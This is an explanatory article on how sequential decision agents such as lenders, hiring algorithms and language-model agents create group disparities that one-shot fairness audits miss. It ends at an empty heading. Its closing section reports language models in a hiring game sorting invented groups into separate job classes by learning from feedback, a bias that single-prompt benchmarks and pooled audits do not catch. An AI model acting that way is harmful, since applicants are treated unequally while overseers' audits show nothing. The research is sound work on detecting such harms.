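# How Sequential Decision Agents Can Create Unfairness That One-Shot Audits Miss

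## What a one-shot fairness audit measures, and what a sequential agent changes

A sequential decision agent is a system that makes repeated decisions, where earlier decisions affect the data it later receives, the way it later behaves, or the people it decides about. Examples include a credit model that a lender retrains every month on its borrowers' repayments, and software that ranks job applicants and learns from past hires. Auditors usually check such systems for unfairness between demographic groups with a one-shot audit, which runs one version of the system on one fixed sample of people at one time and compares the results across groups. According to *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026), organisations typically audit systems for credit, criminal justice and education once, at launch, and rarely monitor them afterwards. Two widely used auditing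 toolkits, AIF360 and Fairlearn, each produce a static report from a single evaluation. An agent can pass a one-shot audit and then create a gap between groups through its own later decisions.

### A lender as a sequential agent

A hypothetical lender receives a stream of loan applications and approves or refuses each one. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose an action based on what it observes about an applicant. At first, the policy is to approve anyone with a credit score of at least 600. The reward is the number that the agent, here the lender, tries to maximize over time. A repaid loan earns the lender $100, a default costs it $400, and a refusal earns nothing.

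The simplest model of this situation is a bandit, a learning problem in which the agent repeatedly picks one option and sees only that option's reward. (The name comes from a gambler choosing among slot machines, or "one-armed bandits".) As Slivkins (2019) points out in *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits*, an algorithm that always picks the first option cannot find out whether the second is better, so it has to explore, which means trying options to learn about them. For the lender, exploration means approving some applicants who currently look like poor risks, to find out whether they are, because the lender never learns whether a refused applicant would have repaid. When the agent sees some facts about the applicant before it chooses, such as a credit score or a postcode, the problem becomes a contextual bandit, and the agent tries to learn the best policy for turning those facts into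 choices.

A basic bandit model assumes that today's loans leave tomorrow's applicants as they were. A Markov decision process (MDP) drops that assumption: each action affects both the reward and the next state of the world. Gohar, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Long-Term Fairness Inquiries and Pursuits in Machine Learning*, give a lending version. The states $s$ are income levels, the actions $a$ are accept and reject, the reward $R$ is the bank's profit, and a transition function gives the probability of each next state, given the present state and the action. The agent looks for the policy that maximises

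$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}R(s_t,a_t)\right]$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$, a number below 1, makes later profit count for less. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a dollar earned two rounds from now counts as 81 cents. Reinforcement learning is the family of methods that search for such a policy by trial and error.

That sum does not take groups of people into account, so fairness has to be measured separately. *Survey on Fair Reinforcement Learning* (Gajane, Saxena and colleagues, 2022) remarks that it is easy to construct a learner that earns the best possible reward with an unacceptable level of fairness.

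### Two measures, computed on 200 applicants

Write $D=1$ when the lender approves an applicant, $Y=1$ when the applicant would repay, and $G$ for the applicant's group. Demographic parity requires equal rates of approval:

$$P(D=1\mid G=A)=P(D=1\mid G=B)$$

Equal opportunity, which Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, introduced, requires equal approval rates among the people who would repay, that is, equal true positive rates:

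$$P(D=1\mid Y=1,G=A)=P(D=1\mid Y=1,G=B)$$

Suppose 100 people from each group apply to the lender, and suppose for the moment that somebody knows which of them would repay.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Would repay | 60 | 40 |
| Approved | 50 | 40 |
| Approved, would repay | 45 | 30 |
| Approved, would default | 5 | 10 |
| Approval rate | 50/100 = 50% | 40/100 = 40% |
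| True positive rate | 45/60 = 75% | 30/40 = 75% |

The disparity, or difference between the groups on the chosen measure, is 10 percentage points for demographic parity and zero for equal opportunity. So on the same day, the lender fails a strict test of demographic parity and passes a strict test of equal opportunity.

Hardt and his co-authors preferred the second measure, equal opportunity, because demographic parity has two problems. In the table, a lender with perfect foresight would approve only the 60 people in group A and the 40 in group B who would repay, and it would fail demographic parity by 20 points. A lender could instead satisfy demographic parity by choosing carefully in one group and carelessly in the other, as long as it approved the same percentage of each. Hardt and his co-authors note that this can happen without bad intent when the lender has little training data on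 one group. Equal opportunity avoids both problems, but the auditor has to know the value of $Y$, including for people the lender turned away.

### The three things an audit holds fixed

Both measures depend only on the joint distribution of decision, group and outcome. An auditor who has those three columns of data can compute them without looking inside the model. Ajarra and Basu (2026), in *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates*, accordingly define an audited property as a function that takes a model and a distribution of data and returns a number. For a sequential agent it helps to split the data into the people and their recorded outcomes, which gives

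$$\text{audit result}=M(\pi_0,\,S_0,\,Y_0)$$

with $\pi_0$ the policy at the time of the audit, $S_0$ the sample of people and $Y_0$ the outcomes on record for them.

Even with all three inputs fixed, the result has sampling error, which tends to make disparities look larger than they are. *Fairness Auditing After Model Updating* (Ceross and Zhu, 2026) gives the example of a model with a rate of exactly 50% in both groups. With 500 observations from one group and 2,000 from the other, audits find an average gap of about 2 points, because taking the absolute value turns chance differences in either direction into positive gaps. A larger sample reduces this error but does not solve a larger problem. After $t$ rounds of decisions, people face $M(\pi_t,S_t,Y_t)$, and the agent has influenced all three inputs.

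**The policy changes through learning.** In the table, the lender's 50 loans to group A earned $4,500 and lost $2,000, an average profit of $50 a loan. Its 40 loans to group B earned $3,000 and lost $4,000, an average loss of $25. Suppose the two groups live in different postcodes, and a crude agent keeps the score threshold, estimates the average profit for each postcode, and continues lending only where the estimate is positive. At its next update, the agent stops lending to group B, even though it doesn't use group membership. The disparity in approval rates rises from 10 points to 50, and the disparity in true positive rates from zero to 75. The auditor was correct to report zero disparity in true positive rates, but that result applied to the policy before the update. Ajarra and Basu note that a comprehensive audit can take several months, and a lender that retrains monthly will have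 replaced the audited policy before such an audit is finished.

**The agent's choice of whom to observe changes which outcomes are recorded.** Of the 200 applicants, the lender learns the outcomes of only the 90 it approved. The 110 it refused include 25 people who would have repaid, 15 in group A and 10 in group B, but the lender's records do not show who they are. This problem, known as selective labels, can make an audit uninformative. Because every recorded repayment comes from an approved applicant, an auditor who computes true positive rates from those records alone will get 100% for both groups under any policy that makes at least some good loans to each. The missing outcomes also limit what the agent can learn. Once it stops lending in group B's postcode, it receives no new repayments from there, and without exploration it has no evidence with which to revise its estimate. That estimate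 was already fragile, since the average profit in group B would have been exactly zero instead of negative if two of the ten defaulters had repaid.

**The people change because the decisions affect them.** Suppose the lender learns nothing and permanently keeps its original rule, a score of at least 600. Suppose also that a default pushes a borrower's score below 600, that everyone else stays on the same side of the line, and that the same 200 people apply again a year later. The rule now approves 45 people in group A and 30 in group B. The disparity in approval rates has grown from 10 points to 15, although the policy has not changed. If the same people would repay as before, the disparity in true positive rates is still zero, so an auditor who tracked only equal opportunity would see no change. On these numbers, the rule has arguably become more accurate, since the 15 people it newly refuses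 all defaulted, but the lender's own loans have still made the audit figure of 10 points out of date. The effects of a decision on a person's later condition are called delayed impact, and they can also depend on whether the lender should have made the loan in the first place.

### Feedback loops

A feedback loop is a cycle in which an agent's decisions alter the data or the people that shape its next decisions. In *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases*, Pagan, Baumann and colleagues (2023) sorted these cycles using dynamical systems theory, the mathematics of how systems change over time. They drew the decision process as a chain of blocks. A person enters from the population, has real characteristics, shows measurable features, receives a prediction and then a decision, and later produces an outcome that may go into the training data. A chain that runs in one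 direction is an open-loop system. If the decision feeds back into an earlier block, the system is closed-loop, and the loop is named after that block. Pagan and colleagues checked the resulting five types against 27 papers on the subject and found that the types covered the examples there. All five can occur in lending. The last column of the table below shows which audit input each loop changes.

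| Loop | What the decision affects | Lending example | Audit input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Who enters the process | People from a group with many refusals stop applying | People |
| Individual | A person's real characteristics | A loan alters someone's actual ability to repay | People |
| Feature | A person's measured characteristics | A default lowers a credit score | People, as measured |
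| ML model | The data used for retraining | Only approved applicants enter the training set | Outcomes, then policy |
| Outcome | The outcome itself | A high interest rate makes default more likely | Outcomes |

The hypothetical lender's withdrawal from a postcode is an ML model loop, and the fall in its defaulters' scores is a feature loop. The distinction between feature and individual loops matters because a credit score can fall while a person's real ability to repay stays the same, which makes the score a faulty measurement. If the ability itself has fallen, as in an individual loop, the data are accurate and the harm is the person's reduced ability to repay.

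Feedback loops can widen or narrow gaps between groups. Pagan and colleagues simulated a recommender system with 1,000 users in two groups. In one version, users who received no recommendation left, and newcomers tended to come from whichever group was already larger. The less interested group shrank from 504 users to 89 over 10,000 steps and stayed there. In another version, the system initially underestimated one group's interest by 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. Each recommendation produced a new, accurate observation of what the user liked, and after 50,000 steps the error had almost disappeared. Pagan and colleagues chose the dynamics of these simulations, so the numbers do not carry over to any real platform. But the simulations do show that the direction of the effect depends on which part of the system the decision reaches and how that part responds.

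### Ordinary drift, and what freezing the policy achieves

Audit results also go out of date for reasons unrelated to the agent. A pandemic or a financial crisis changes who applies for loans and who repays them. This is drift, which differs from a feedback loop because it would have happened whatever the agent had decided. Retraining alone does not create a feedback loop either. If a lender retrains on repayment data that it would have received regardless of its decisions, its policy changes over time but the system remains open-loop.

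The two causes are often hard to separate in real records. In *Applied and Filtered*, Galdón-Clavell (2026) audited Barcelona Activa, a public employment agency whose analysts search for candidates on another company's platform. The gap between men's and women's shortlisting rates narrowed from about 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to less than 1.3 in 2022, with no documented retraining or deliberate intervention. Over the same years, the overall rates fell from roughly 18% to 9%, plausibly because applications grew faster than vacancies. Halving every rate would by itself cut a 6.5-point gap to a little over 3, which accounts for a good part of the narrowing, but the aggregated data are not enough to explain the rest. The case supports Galdón-Clavell's description of any single audit as a "snapshot of a moving target", but it is not evidence of a feedback loop.

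Repeating the audit every month would show that the number had moved but not why, because two quite different histories can produce the same joint distribution of decisions, groups and outcomes. A partial remedy is to keep a copy of the original model and score the same new people with both versions. Ceross and Zhu study this comparison, which is $M(\pi_t,S_t,Y_t)-M(\pi_0,S_t,Y_t)$ in the notation above. Both terms use the same people and outcomes, so the difference isolates the effect of the policy change on that population. It leaves out the agent's earlier effects on the population, because both versions are applied to people whose scores, incomes and willingness to apply the live agent has helped shape. Ceross and Zhu therefore say that causal claims need further assumptions when a model's decisions alter later outcomes or determine which outcomes anyone observes.

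For the same reason, freezing a policy after a successful audit gives a lender only limited protection. Freezing stops the ML model loop and the outcome loop, which closes only when the altered outcomes are used in the model's development. The sampling, individual and feature loops can continue because they need no retraining. Gohar and colleagues use the term "one-step feedback" for a class of models in which the population responds to a deployed policy and fairness shifts without any update to the model.

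## Learning only from the people the agent selects

A lender that learns only from the loans it makes can permanently exclude a creditworthy group, even if its decisions don't change anyone's finances. If a few early borrowers from the group happen to default, the lender can stop lending to the group and never collect the repayment data that would correct its estimate. This is the simplest form of the ML model loop.

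### How five loans can shut out a group

Suppose that members of two groups, A and B, each have an 80% chance of repaying a loan, but the bank does not know this. The bank breaks even if 70% of its loans are repaid, so lending to either group would be profitable. It lends to each group as long as that group's estimated repayment rate, the share of the group's past loans that were repaid, is at least 70%. The bank has made 500 loans to group A but only 5 to group B, whose members have just begun to apply.

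If three or fewer of the five borrowers in group B repay, the estimate is 60% or lower and the bank stops lending to the group. The chance of that is one minus the chances of four and of five repayments:

$$1-5(0.8)^4(0.2)-(0.8)^5\approx 0.26$$

The bank would make the same mistake about group A only if fewer than 350 of its 500 borrowers repaid. The expected number is 400, and the chance of it falling below 350 is less than one in ten million. The groups are equally creditworthy and face the same rule, yet the risk of wrongful exclusion is 26% for group B and practically zero for group A.

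If three of the five repay, the bank's estimate of group B's repayment rate stays at 60%, because the bank makes no new loans that could change it. Only underestimates become permanent in this way, since a bank that overestimates a group keeps lending to it, sees the defaults, and lowers its estimate.

Checking more often increases the risk that the bank drops group B. A bank that recalculates after every loan will also drop the group if four of the first five borrowers repay and the sixth defaults, because 4/6 is only 67%. That brings the risk to 34% by the sixth loan. The estimate can still fall below the cutoff after later loans, though this becomes less likely as the record grows.

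Whether more data improves the bank's lending depends on whose data it is. *Fair Decisions Despite Imperfect Predictions* (Kilbertus, Gomez-Rodriguez and colleagues, 2019) simulates a new bank using the distribution of FICO scores, a widely used American credit score, in a population that is 80% white and 20% Black. This bank also needs 70% of its loans repaid. It first lends only to people above a cut-off score, fits a model that predicts repayment from the score, and then lends to everyone whose predicted chance of repaying exceeds 70%. When the starting cut-off was 650 or higher, the final lending rule was essentially useless however much data the bank collected, because none of the data came from people with lower scores. More lenient starting cut-offs could lead to nearly optimal rules. The harshest ones also produced rules that satisfied demographic parity, so an auditor who compared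 only the two groups' approval rates would have passed some of the worst lenders in the simulation.

Kilbertus and colleagues also proved a general version of the trap. An update to a policy is non-exploring if it never approves anyone whom the old policy would have refused. Under such updates, the set of refused people can only stay the same or grow, so a bank that starts out stricter than the best policy never reaches it. If each update $t$ instead has at most a probability $\delta_t$ of exploring by accident, the probability that the bank still has not reached the best policy after $T$ updates is at least $1-\sum_{t=0}^{T}\delta_t$.

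Many standard learning algorithms fit this description some of the time, because they change their decision rule only in response to errors on the training data. If a bank is so strict that all its borrowers repay, there are no errors to correct, so the rule stays the same and the bank learns nothing about the people it refuses.

### What the bank's records show an auditor

Suppose an auditor arrives after the bank has dropped group B. In the bank's files, 400 of 500 borrowers in group A repaid and 3 of 5 in group B did, so the bank's decision looks sensible. The bank approves everyone in group A who would repay and nobody in group B who would, so the true positive rates differ by 100 percentage points. But, as with the earlier lender, the rate calculated from recorded outcomes is 100% for both groups.

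Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels*, prove that the equal-opportunity gap among accepted people is always zero. Other measures can also hide disparities, though less completely. For example, the groups may have equal shares of good borrowers among the people a lender accepts but unequal shares in the population. An agent penalized for disparity among accepted people can lower the penalty by changing whom it accepts, without any improvement for anyone else.

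A careful auditor would still have two clues. Demographic parity can be measured without repayment outcomes, so the application files would show the 100-point gap in approval rates, though not whether the refusals were justified. Group B's repayment rate is also based on only five loans, three of which were repaid, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about 15% to 95% and includes group A's rate of 80%.

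The obvious repair is to predict the missing outcomes with a model and run the audit on the completed data. Valdrighi and colleagues worked out how this goes wrong. Let $r_G$ be the share of group $G$ that the lender refuses, and let $\epsilon_G$ be the average prediction error on those refused people, that is, their predicted repayment rate minus their actual one. If $\Delta$ is the true gap between the groups' shares of people who would repay, the auditor observes

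$$\tilde\Delta=\Delta+(r_A\epsilon_A-r_B\epsilon_B)$$

In the running example, the true gap in creditworthiness is zero. The bank refuses nobody in group A and everybody in group B, so $r_A=0$ and $r_B=1$. A model trained on the five loans predicts a 60% repayment rate for group B, but the true rate is 80%, so $\epsilon_B=-0.2$ and the auditor finds a 20-point gap.

For equal opportunity, the error multiplies each group's true positive rate instead of adding to it. The auditor observes the true rate times $1-r_G\epsilon_G/\tilde\phi_G$, where $\tilde\phi_G$ is the share of the group that repays according to the completed data. For example, a lender might refuse 60 of 100 applicants in group B, of whom 30 would have repaid, and approve the other 40, of whom 30 would repay. The true positive rate is 30/60, or 50%. If the model predicts that only 10 of the refused applicants would have repaid,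 the auditor calculates 30/40, or 75%. If group A's true rate is 75% and the model is right about group A, the audit misses a 25-point disparity. Underestimating group B's repayment can both cause the wrongful refusals and hide them from the audit.

A small observed gap is therefore good evidence of a small true gap only when the prediction error is small too. Valdrighi and colleagues prove that, for their additive measures, the true gap stays within a tolerance $\omega$ if the observed gap and the error term are each at most $\omega/2$. The lender can't measure its error on refused people directly, but it can estimate a bound from people it accepted in the past, giving more weight to those who resemble the refused. The bound is loose when the accepted and refused populations look very different, so the researchers' reinforcement learning algorithm, SELLF, penalizes both that difference and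 the observed gap while optimizing for profit.

The test used a simulated lending market where each borrower's score, from 1 to 10, rises by one after a repayment and falls by one after a default. Each agent began with 1,000 units of money. The target was a disparity of at most 0.05 in true positive rates.

| Agent | True disparity | Final money |
|---|---|---|
| Maximises profit only | 0.38 | 1,625 |
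| Best existing fairness method, using accepted people's outcomes | 0.30 | 1,630 |
| Fairness method given everyone's true outcomes | 0.05 | 1,157 |
| SELLF | 0.03 | 1,246 |

The existing fairness methods behaved much like the pure profit-maximiser because the disparity they tried to reduce was always zero. SELLF did slightly better on both counts than the method with access to the truth, but its gain of 246 was only about 40% of the profit-maximiser's. In a simulation of school admissions, no method met the target for the gap in students' chances of passing an exam. The gap was 0.12 with SELLF and 0.15 with the agent that ignored fairness.

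The guarantee also holds only if the lender has been exploring, meaning that everyone it might refuse had some chance of acceptance under its present or earlier policies. If the lender has never lent to a group, the algorithm has no data from that group to reweight, so the method cannot repair the audit.

### How much exploration, and of whom

Kilbertus and colleagues define an exploring policy as one that gives every kind of applicant a nonzero chance of approval. Deciding every application by coin toss would qualify and produce data that represent the whole population, but few lenders could afford it and few people would want a court to grant bail that way. Much smaller probabilities are enough in principle. The lender records each borrower's probability of approval and weights the outcome by the inverse of that probability, so a borrower who had a 5% chance of approval counts as 20 people.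 This technique, called inverse propensity weighting, estimates the average outcome for the full population. The estimate gets noisy when the probabilities are tiny, because a single default can then count as hundreds.

Exploration could also follow a fixed rule, such as approving every twentieth applicant who would otherwise be refused. For lending, Kilbertus and colleagues suggest a "semi-logistic" policy that always approves people the model predicts to be profitable and randomizes decisions only for the others, so that no applicant with a good prediction is refused a loan for the sake of exploration.

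In the running example, suppose a repaid loan earns the bank \$30 and a default costs it \$70, so the bank breaks even at a 70% repayment rate. If it now lends to one in twenty applicants from group B, it will have made 50 exploratory loans after 1,000 applications. With the original five loans included, the bank has about a 94% chance of raising its estimate of the group's repayment rate back above 70%. It earns \$500 on average from the 50 loans, because the group's true repayment rate is 80%. If the true rate were 60%, on average the bank would lose \$500 and 20 of the 50 borrowers would default.

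So the bank's own stake is modest, and the applicants bear much of the cost. While the experiment runs, the bank refuses 950 people in group B, of whom about 760 would have repaid. Faster exploration would shorten their wait, but if the group turned out to be a poor risk, more people would have taken on loans they could not repay. A default is a serious matter for a borrower, and a lender that explores only in groups it knows little about concentrates that risk there too. The information mostly benefits people who apply later. (It also benefits auditors, who can use randomised approvals as evidence.)

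### Exploration as a burden on other people

Raghavan, Slivkins and colleagues (2018), in *The Externalities of Exploration and How Data Diversity Helps Exploitation*, treat this burden as an externality, a side effect of one party's presence on another. Without future users to learn for, an agent would always choose what looks best for the current user, so future users impose the burden of exploration on present ones. In the same way, the presence of a majority can affect a minority. Regret is the reward an agent loses by not following the best policy from the start, and minority regret is the part of that loss that falls on minority users. The majority's effect is the difference in minority regret between running the same algorithm on everyone and running it on the minority alone.

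Data from the majority can help or harm the minority. Raghavan and colleagues constructed a case, loosely inspired by driving directions, for a standard exploring algorithm, LinUCB. Minority regret stayed constant when LinUCB served only the minority, but grew at least in proportion to $\sqrt{T}$ when it served everyone, where $T$ is the number of users. Between 10,000 and a million users, $\sqrt{T}$ grows tenfold. In a slight variation of the example, the minority was much better off in the mixed population. The researchers then proved that no algorithm can always match the better of the two outcomes, even approximately. The harm comes from the order in which the algorithm learns things and which users are present at the time. Conflicting interests don't explain it, because a single policy in their model is best for every user.

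These are worst cases. When users' characteristics contain enough random variation, Raghavan and colleagues show that a greedy algorithm, which always takes the option that currently looks best, does almost as well as any other, and the majority's harmful effect on the minority nearly vanishes. The variety among users provides information that the algorithm would otherwise have to explore to get. This is encouraging for news recommendation, the sort of application they had in mind, where every choice produces a reaction from the user. It is much less encouraging for lending, because a refusal produces no information. In the running example, the bank also reduces each group to a single number, so the variety within group B can't help once lending there has stopped.

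Lee, Padh and colleagues (2026) also point out, in *Fairness under uncertainty in sequential decisions*, that random exploration can give two applicants with the same characteristics different answers. This conflicts with individual fairness, the idea that similar people deserve similar treatment, and might in some circumstances breach European non-discrimination law. A policy that benefits a group in the long run can still create liability for individual decisions. Customers may not accept chance as a fair way to allocate credit, especially if the procedure is unfamiliar, and the benefits can arrive too late. Lee and colleagues note that in experiments by Kilbertus and colleagues, randomised policies overtook deterministic ones only at the fiftieth time step, which a lender that updates quarterly would take more than twelve years to reach.

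Lee and colleagues describe the legal status of exploration in high-risk settings as unclear, but they do not conclude that lenders should avoid it. They propose directing it at applicants for whom the model is uncertain, because they argue that people from historically excluded groups should not be disadvantaged by the lender's lack of data about them. To illustrate, they simulated ten quarters of lending with five methods. The first was an ordinary model that did not explore. The next three gave some loans to applicants in a middle band of predicted risk. One chose them at random, one in proportion to their predicted chance of repayment, and one from those whose confidence interval overlapped the approval threshold. The fifth method did not explore but included the estimated value of refused loans in its training objective.

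The results offer little support for exploration itself. When the simulated records contained moderate bias in the outcomes, the method that counted refused loans reduced the disparities substantially with little or no loss of profit. The three exploring methods performed much like the ordinary model, probably for two reasons. First, the simulation gave every method a first quarter in which all outcomes were visible, so none started in the position of a bank with five loans. Second, when records misstate who repaid, collecting more of them does not remove the error.

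The remaining method's success also needs careful interpretation. For each refused applicant, its objective adds $pg-(1-p)l$, where $p$ is the predicted chance of repayment, $g$ the gain on a repaid loan and $l$ the loss on a default. This sum rises with $p$, so training tends to raise the predictions for refused applicants, regardless of whether they would repay. That optimism is useful when the records understate one group's repayments, but would be less useful otherwise. The method did earn a lower profit when the data contained no bias.

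### Exploration in hiring

*Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2020) provides the most detailed evidence from real applicants. It uses records of 88,666 applications to a Fortune 500 company between January 2016 and April 2019, for jobs in fields such as consulting and data science. Recruiters rejected 95% of applicants from their résumés, and only about one interview in ten led to a hire. Such a company also has selective labels, because it never finds out how the people it did not interview would have done.

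They compared the recruiters with two algorithms. A supervised learning model estimated each applicant's chance of being hired if interviewed and picked the highest. The other algorithm, of a type called upper confidence bound (UCB), started from the same estimate and added a bonus for uncertainty:

$$\text{score}=\text{estimated chance of hire}+1.96\times\text{uncertainty}$$

The uncertainty term is larger for applicants whose education, work history or demographic characteristics are unusual in the training data. Both algorithms trained on applications from 2016 and 2017, then selected from the 2018 and 2019 applications, updating after every 100 applicants. They filled the same number of interview slots as the recruiters had.

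| | Recruiters | Supervised learning | UCB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black or Hispanic share of those selected | 9.4% | 4.2% | 24.3% |
| Women's share of those selected | 34% | 41% | 38% |
| Interviewees hired | 10% | 32% (estimated) | 27% (estimated) |

Black and Hispanic people made up 13% of the applicants. Their share of those selected by the supervised model was about a third of that, even though the model kept learning from its own choices. Their share of those selected by the UCB algorithm was nearly double their share of applicants. Neither algorithm had been instructed to pursue diversity. Because it explored, the UCB algorithm produced about five fewer hires per hundred interviews than the supervised model, but both still did far better than the recruiters. The number of interviews was fixed, so selecting more Black and Hispanic applicants meant selecting fewer others. The Asian share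 of those selected fell from 57% under the recruiters to 43% under the UCB algorithm, while the white share stayed at about a third.

Removing race, ethnicity and gender from the UCB algorithm's data reduced the Black and Hispanic share to 14%, still above the recruiters' figure. Li and colleagues also tried the supervised model with quotas that matched the applicant pool, which lowered the estimated hiring rate to about 10%. The quotas forced the model to select a nearly constant number from each group in every batch of 100, regardless of who had applied.

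Neither algorithm chose who was actually interviewed, so Li and colleagues used inverse propensity weighting to estimate the hiring rates of the algorithms' picks from similar applicants whom the recruiters did interview. These estimates would be misleading if recruiters had screened out weak candidates using information missing from the data. The company assigned applicants to screeners at random, so the researchers could check for this. Candidates who got past strict screeners were no more likely to be hired than those who got past lenient ones, which is fairly reassuring. The algorithms could also update only on people whom both they and the recruiters had selected. This limitation is harder to resolve, and it means the study does not show what either algorithm would have learned in live use.

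Over the 16 months, neither algorithm visibly learned anything. To see how learning might work, Li and colleagues altered the data so that the hiring rate of Black interviewees climbed steadily to 100% during 2018. The UCB algorithm soon detected the change and selected more Black applicants. The supervised model took much longer to do so because it selected so few of them for interviews. When the researchers instead made minority applicants' hiring rates fall, the UCB algorithm sharply reduced the number it chose. Exploration can correct a mistaken estimate of a group's hiring rate, but the corrected estimate may be lower.

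Exploring is far easier in hiring than in lending or bail. An unsuccessful interview takes some staff time and an afternoon of the applicant's, but a loan applicant may end up in default, and a mistaken bail decision can harm a third party.

### When the feedback is biased as well

Exploration works only if the outcomes it produces are trustworthy. Unlike loan repayment, interview performance is a matter of opinion, and the interviewers are often people the company hired earlier. Faw, Caramanis and Hoffmann (2025), in *On Mitigating Affinity Bias through Bandits with Evolving Biased Feedback*, model a company whose evaluators favour people like themselves. Each option in their bandit is a group of candidates with similar traits. The company sees each group's average quality multiplied by a factor that rises with the group's share of past hires, never the true average itself.

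For example, suppose two groups have true averages of 0.4 and 0.6, and the factor that multiplies each average is the group's share of the staff. If the company starts with 20 people from the weaker group and 10 from the stronger, the weaker group appears to score 0.4 × 20/30, or 0.27, and the stronger 0.6 × 10/30, or 0.20. The company therefore hires from the weaker group. After 100 such hires, the apparent scores are 0.37 and 0.05. The error grows as the company gathers more evidence, whereas in the lending example it stayed the same.

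Standard exploring algorithms, including UCB, can fail here. Faw and colleagues prove that UCB's losses can keep growing in proportion to the number of hires, and in their simulations it sometimes favoured the worse group even when the initial staff came mostly from the better one. Even a company that knows the exact bias cannot easily correct the scores. Dividing them by the bias factor restores the right average but multiplies the variance by the inverse square of that factor, which is 169 for a group with 10 of 130 staff.

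The company can successfully compare groups by hiring from each in turn, in equal numbers, and dropping a group only when its scores are clearly lower. Equal turns gradually even out the groups' shares, so the bias affects them all about equally and mostly cancels out of the comparison. Faw and colleagues prove that this is close to the best any algorithm can do in their model, given a long enough run of hires whose length the company knows in advance. Even then, if the bias is proportional to a group's share, the unavoidable loss exceeds that of an ordinary bandit by a factor that grows roughly with the square of the number of groups.

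The model also assumes that some groups are better than others on average and that the company aims to find the best one. Faw and colleagues consider this harmless when the groups are skill sets but problematic when they are defined by race or sex. For protected groups, they suggest a contextual bandit, which would assess candidates individually, but they leave that analysis to future work.

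## Group biases that language-model agents form while making decisions

A company can use a large language model as a sequential agent by having it choose a candidate for each vacancy in a series and telling it how its earlier choices turned out. The model's weights, the numbers learned in training, stay the same throughout. The model learns in context, meaning that the record of earlier rounds is in its prompt and influences its next choice. Its policy depends on both the weights and that record, so it can still change after an audit even if the weights are frozen.

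### A hiring game with four invented groups

The main evidence comes from a game that psychologists first gave to people. *Globally Inaccurate Stereotypes Can Result From Locally Adaptive Exploration* (Bai, Fiske and Griffiths, 2022) treated choosing among social groups as a bandit problem. A person who has a rewarding first encounter with one group has little reason to try the others, even if they are just as good. In online experiments with 2,404 people, this was enough to produce false beliefs about groups that did not differ.

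In a 2025 follow-up, Bai and Griffiths, again with Fiske, turned the idea into a hiring game. The player advises the mayor of a fictional city whose residents belong to four groups, the Tufa, Aima, Reku and Weki. In each of 40 rounds, a job opens and one person from each group applies. The player picks one and immediately learns whether the hire succeeded. The 20 jobs fall into four classes, by whether people associate them with competence (lawyers), warmth (childcare aides), both (doctors) or neither (janitors). The player does not know that every applicant has a 90% chance of success at every job. Players still sent different groups to different classes of job, and afterwards rated some groups as more competent or caring than others.

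This resembles the lender's lock-in, but it usually starts with good luck, since the first Tufa doctor will probably succeed. Because every choice has the same expected reward, hiring only Tufa doctors from then on does not lower the player's expected reward, so a check on the agent's performance would not reveal the habit.

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration*, had 16 language models play the game, with each model playing 30 times for each type of prompt. The leading models were GPT-4o, o3, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 4 Maverick, Qwen 2.5 72B and DeepSeek-R1. All date from mid-2025 or earlier, so they are well behind the best models of late 2026.

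Their main measure, the stratification index, captures how far each group's hires concentrate in particular classes of job. If $p_{g,j}$ is the share of group $g$'s hires that went to job class $j$, the index for one run is

$$\text{SI}=2-\frac{1}{4}\sum_{g}H(p_g),\qquad H(p_g)=-\sum_{j}p_{g,j}\log_2 p_{g,j}$$

The entropy $H$ is 2 when a group's hires are spread evenly over the four classes and 0 when they are all in one class. The index therefore runs from 0, which means no stratification, to 2, which means each group works in only one class of job. Wu and colleagues averaged the index over runs.

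| Who chose | Stratification index |
|---|---|
| Random assignment | 0.25 |
| People | 0.84 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B, reasoning in writing first | 0.89 |
| Leading models, average | 1.39 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.41 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, answering directly | 1.79 |
| o3 | 1.83 |

Random assignment scores above zero because each group gets only about ten hires, which rarely split evenly over four classes. A group with about three quarters of its hires in one class and the rest spread evenly would match the human score of 0.84. To match the models' average of 1.39, it would need about nine tenths in one class.

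### Bias that differs from run to run

Wu and colleagues checked whether the models already associated the invented group names with particular jobs before the game began. If a model associated "Tufa" with doctors, for example, Tufas would become doctors in every run. The researchers compared each group's mix of jobs between runs, on a scale where 0 means identical mixes and 1 means no overlap. The models averaged 0.52 and people 0.47, so a group that got the doctors' jobs in one run often got the janitors' jobs in another. When the researchers substituted white, Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants and jobs that carry racial stereotypes, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash stratified the groups about as strongly, but the variation between runs fell to between 0.14 and 0.30 because the models mostly reproduced associations from training.

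Wu and colleagues also asked models to fill single vacancies with no history, 400 times for each model and prompt. The resulting indices were between 0.03 and 0.23. They compared these with a random score of 0.25, which is too generous because chance alone should produce only about 0.02 when 400 hires split evenly among the groups. Claude Sonnet 4, when answering directly, had the highest index and unusually low variation between runs, at 0.30. It probably began with a mild preference, but one far too small to explain its later score of 1.79. For most of the others, learning during the run is a better explanation than an initial preference.

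The variation also makes the bias harder for auditors to detect. If a company runs 30 separate copies of the agent and an auditor pools their decisions, opposite biases will largely cancel out, even though each copy has segregated its own workforce.

### The contrast with single-prompt benchmarks

Developers often test language models for bias with isolated questions. One such benchmark, BBQ, describes ambiguous situations and checks whether the model relies on stereotypes to interpret them. Newer and larger models generally do better on BBQ, but in the hiring game, the newer or larger models stratified significantly more in all six model families that Wu and colleagues compared. Claude Sonnet 4's stratification index was over eight times that of Claude 3 Haiku, an older and smaller model that hired about as evenly as random assignment. Across models, better BBQ scores were associated with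 more stratification.

Wu and colleagues suggest that stronger models draw more precise inferences from past outcomes, and so are quicker to repeat a choice that worked. An older model may look fair in the game partly because it uses the feedback less. This explanation is compatible with a good BBQ score, since BBQ provides no feedback to learn from. The single-vacancy test shows the same thing more directly, because it is in effect a one-shot audit on the same task in which the agent later stratifies.

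### Attempts to reduce the stratification

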